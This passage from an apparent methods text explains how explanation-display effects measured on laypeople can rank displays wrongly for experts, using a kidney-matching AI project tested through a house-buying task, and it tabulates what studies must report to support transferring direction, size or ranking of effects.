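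A lay study can rank two displays in the wrong order for experts even when both displays help everyone, because the ranking depends on the difference between their effects. Suppose display A adds 4 points for laypeople and 2 for experts, while display B adds 3 points for each. The lay study would correctly indicate that both displays help experts, but choosing a display from its results would give experts the worse one. The text explanation in the skin experiment may be a real example of such a reversal.

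Some researchers rely on rankings from non-expert studies because they have no practical alternative. Missouri S&T's *Translating Human Subjects Research Across Domains* describes a project on AI for matching donated kidneys to patients. Surgeons and transplant coordinators are too busy for repeated experiments, so the team tests explanation formats online in a house-buying task and plans to try the ones that work well in a simulated transplant setting. The team chose housing because many people know something about it, the data come in tables, and two experts can reasonably disagree about a decision.

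These similarities make transfer more plausible, since participants can use their own knowledge instead of just accepting the AI's answer. But a home buyer's knowledge of houses may be much shallower than a surgeon's knowledge of kidneys. If the team tests only the winning format on surgeons, it can't discover whether another would have suited them better. If it also tests the runner-up and a display without an explanation, it would detect a large reversal in how the formats rank, provided enough surgeons take part.

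The next table lists what a paper must report for readers to judge each kind of transfer.

| What the reader wants to carry over | What must be true | What the paper must report |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The effect has the same sign at every level of expertise among real users, or the mix of users is known | The effect at each level, with its confidence interval and the number of participants |
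| Size | All the assumptions of reweighting hold | The same, plus how the team measured expertise, unaided accuracy, acceptance and catch rates at each level, the model's accuracy, and how the team chose its errors |
| Ranking | One display beats the other at every level, or the mix of users is known | The difference between each pair of displays at each level, with its confidence interval, including a display with only the label and the model's confidence |

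For all three, the paper must also describe what participants could see, how they were paid, and whether they learned the right answers. If the researchers publish the knowledge test and the individual decisions, a hospital can give its own staff the same test in a few minutes and calculate the average for its own mix of users.
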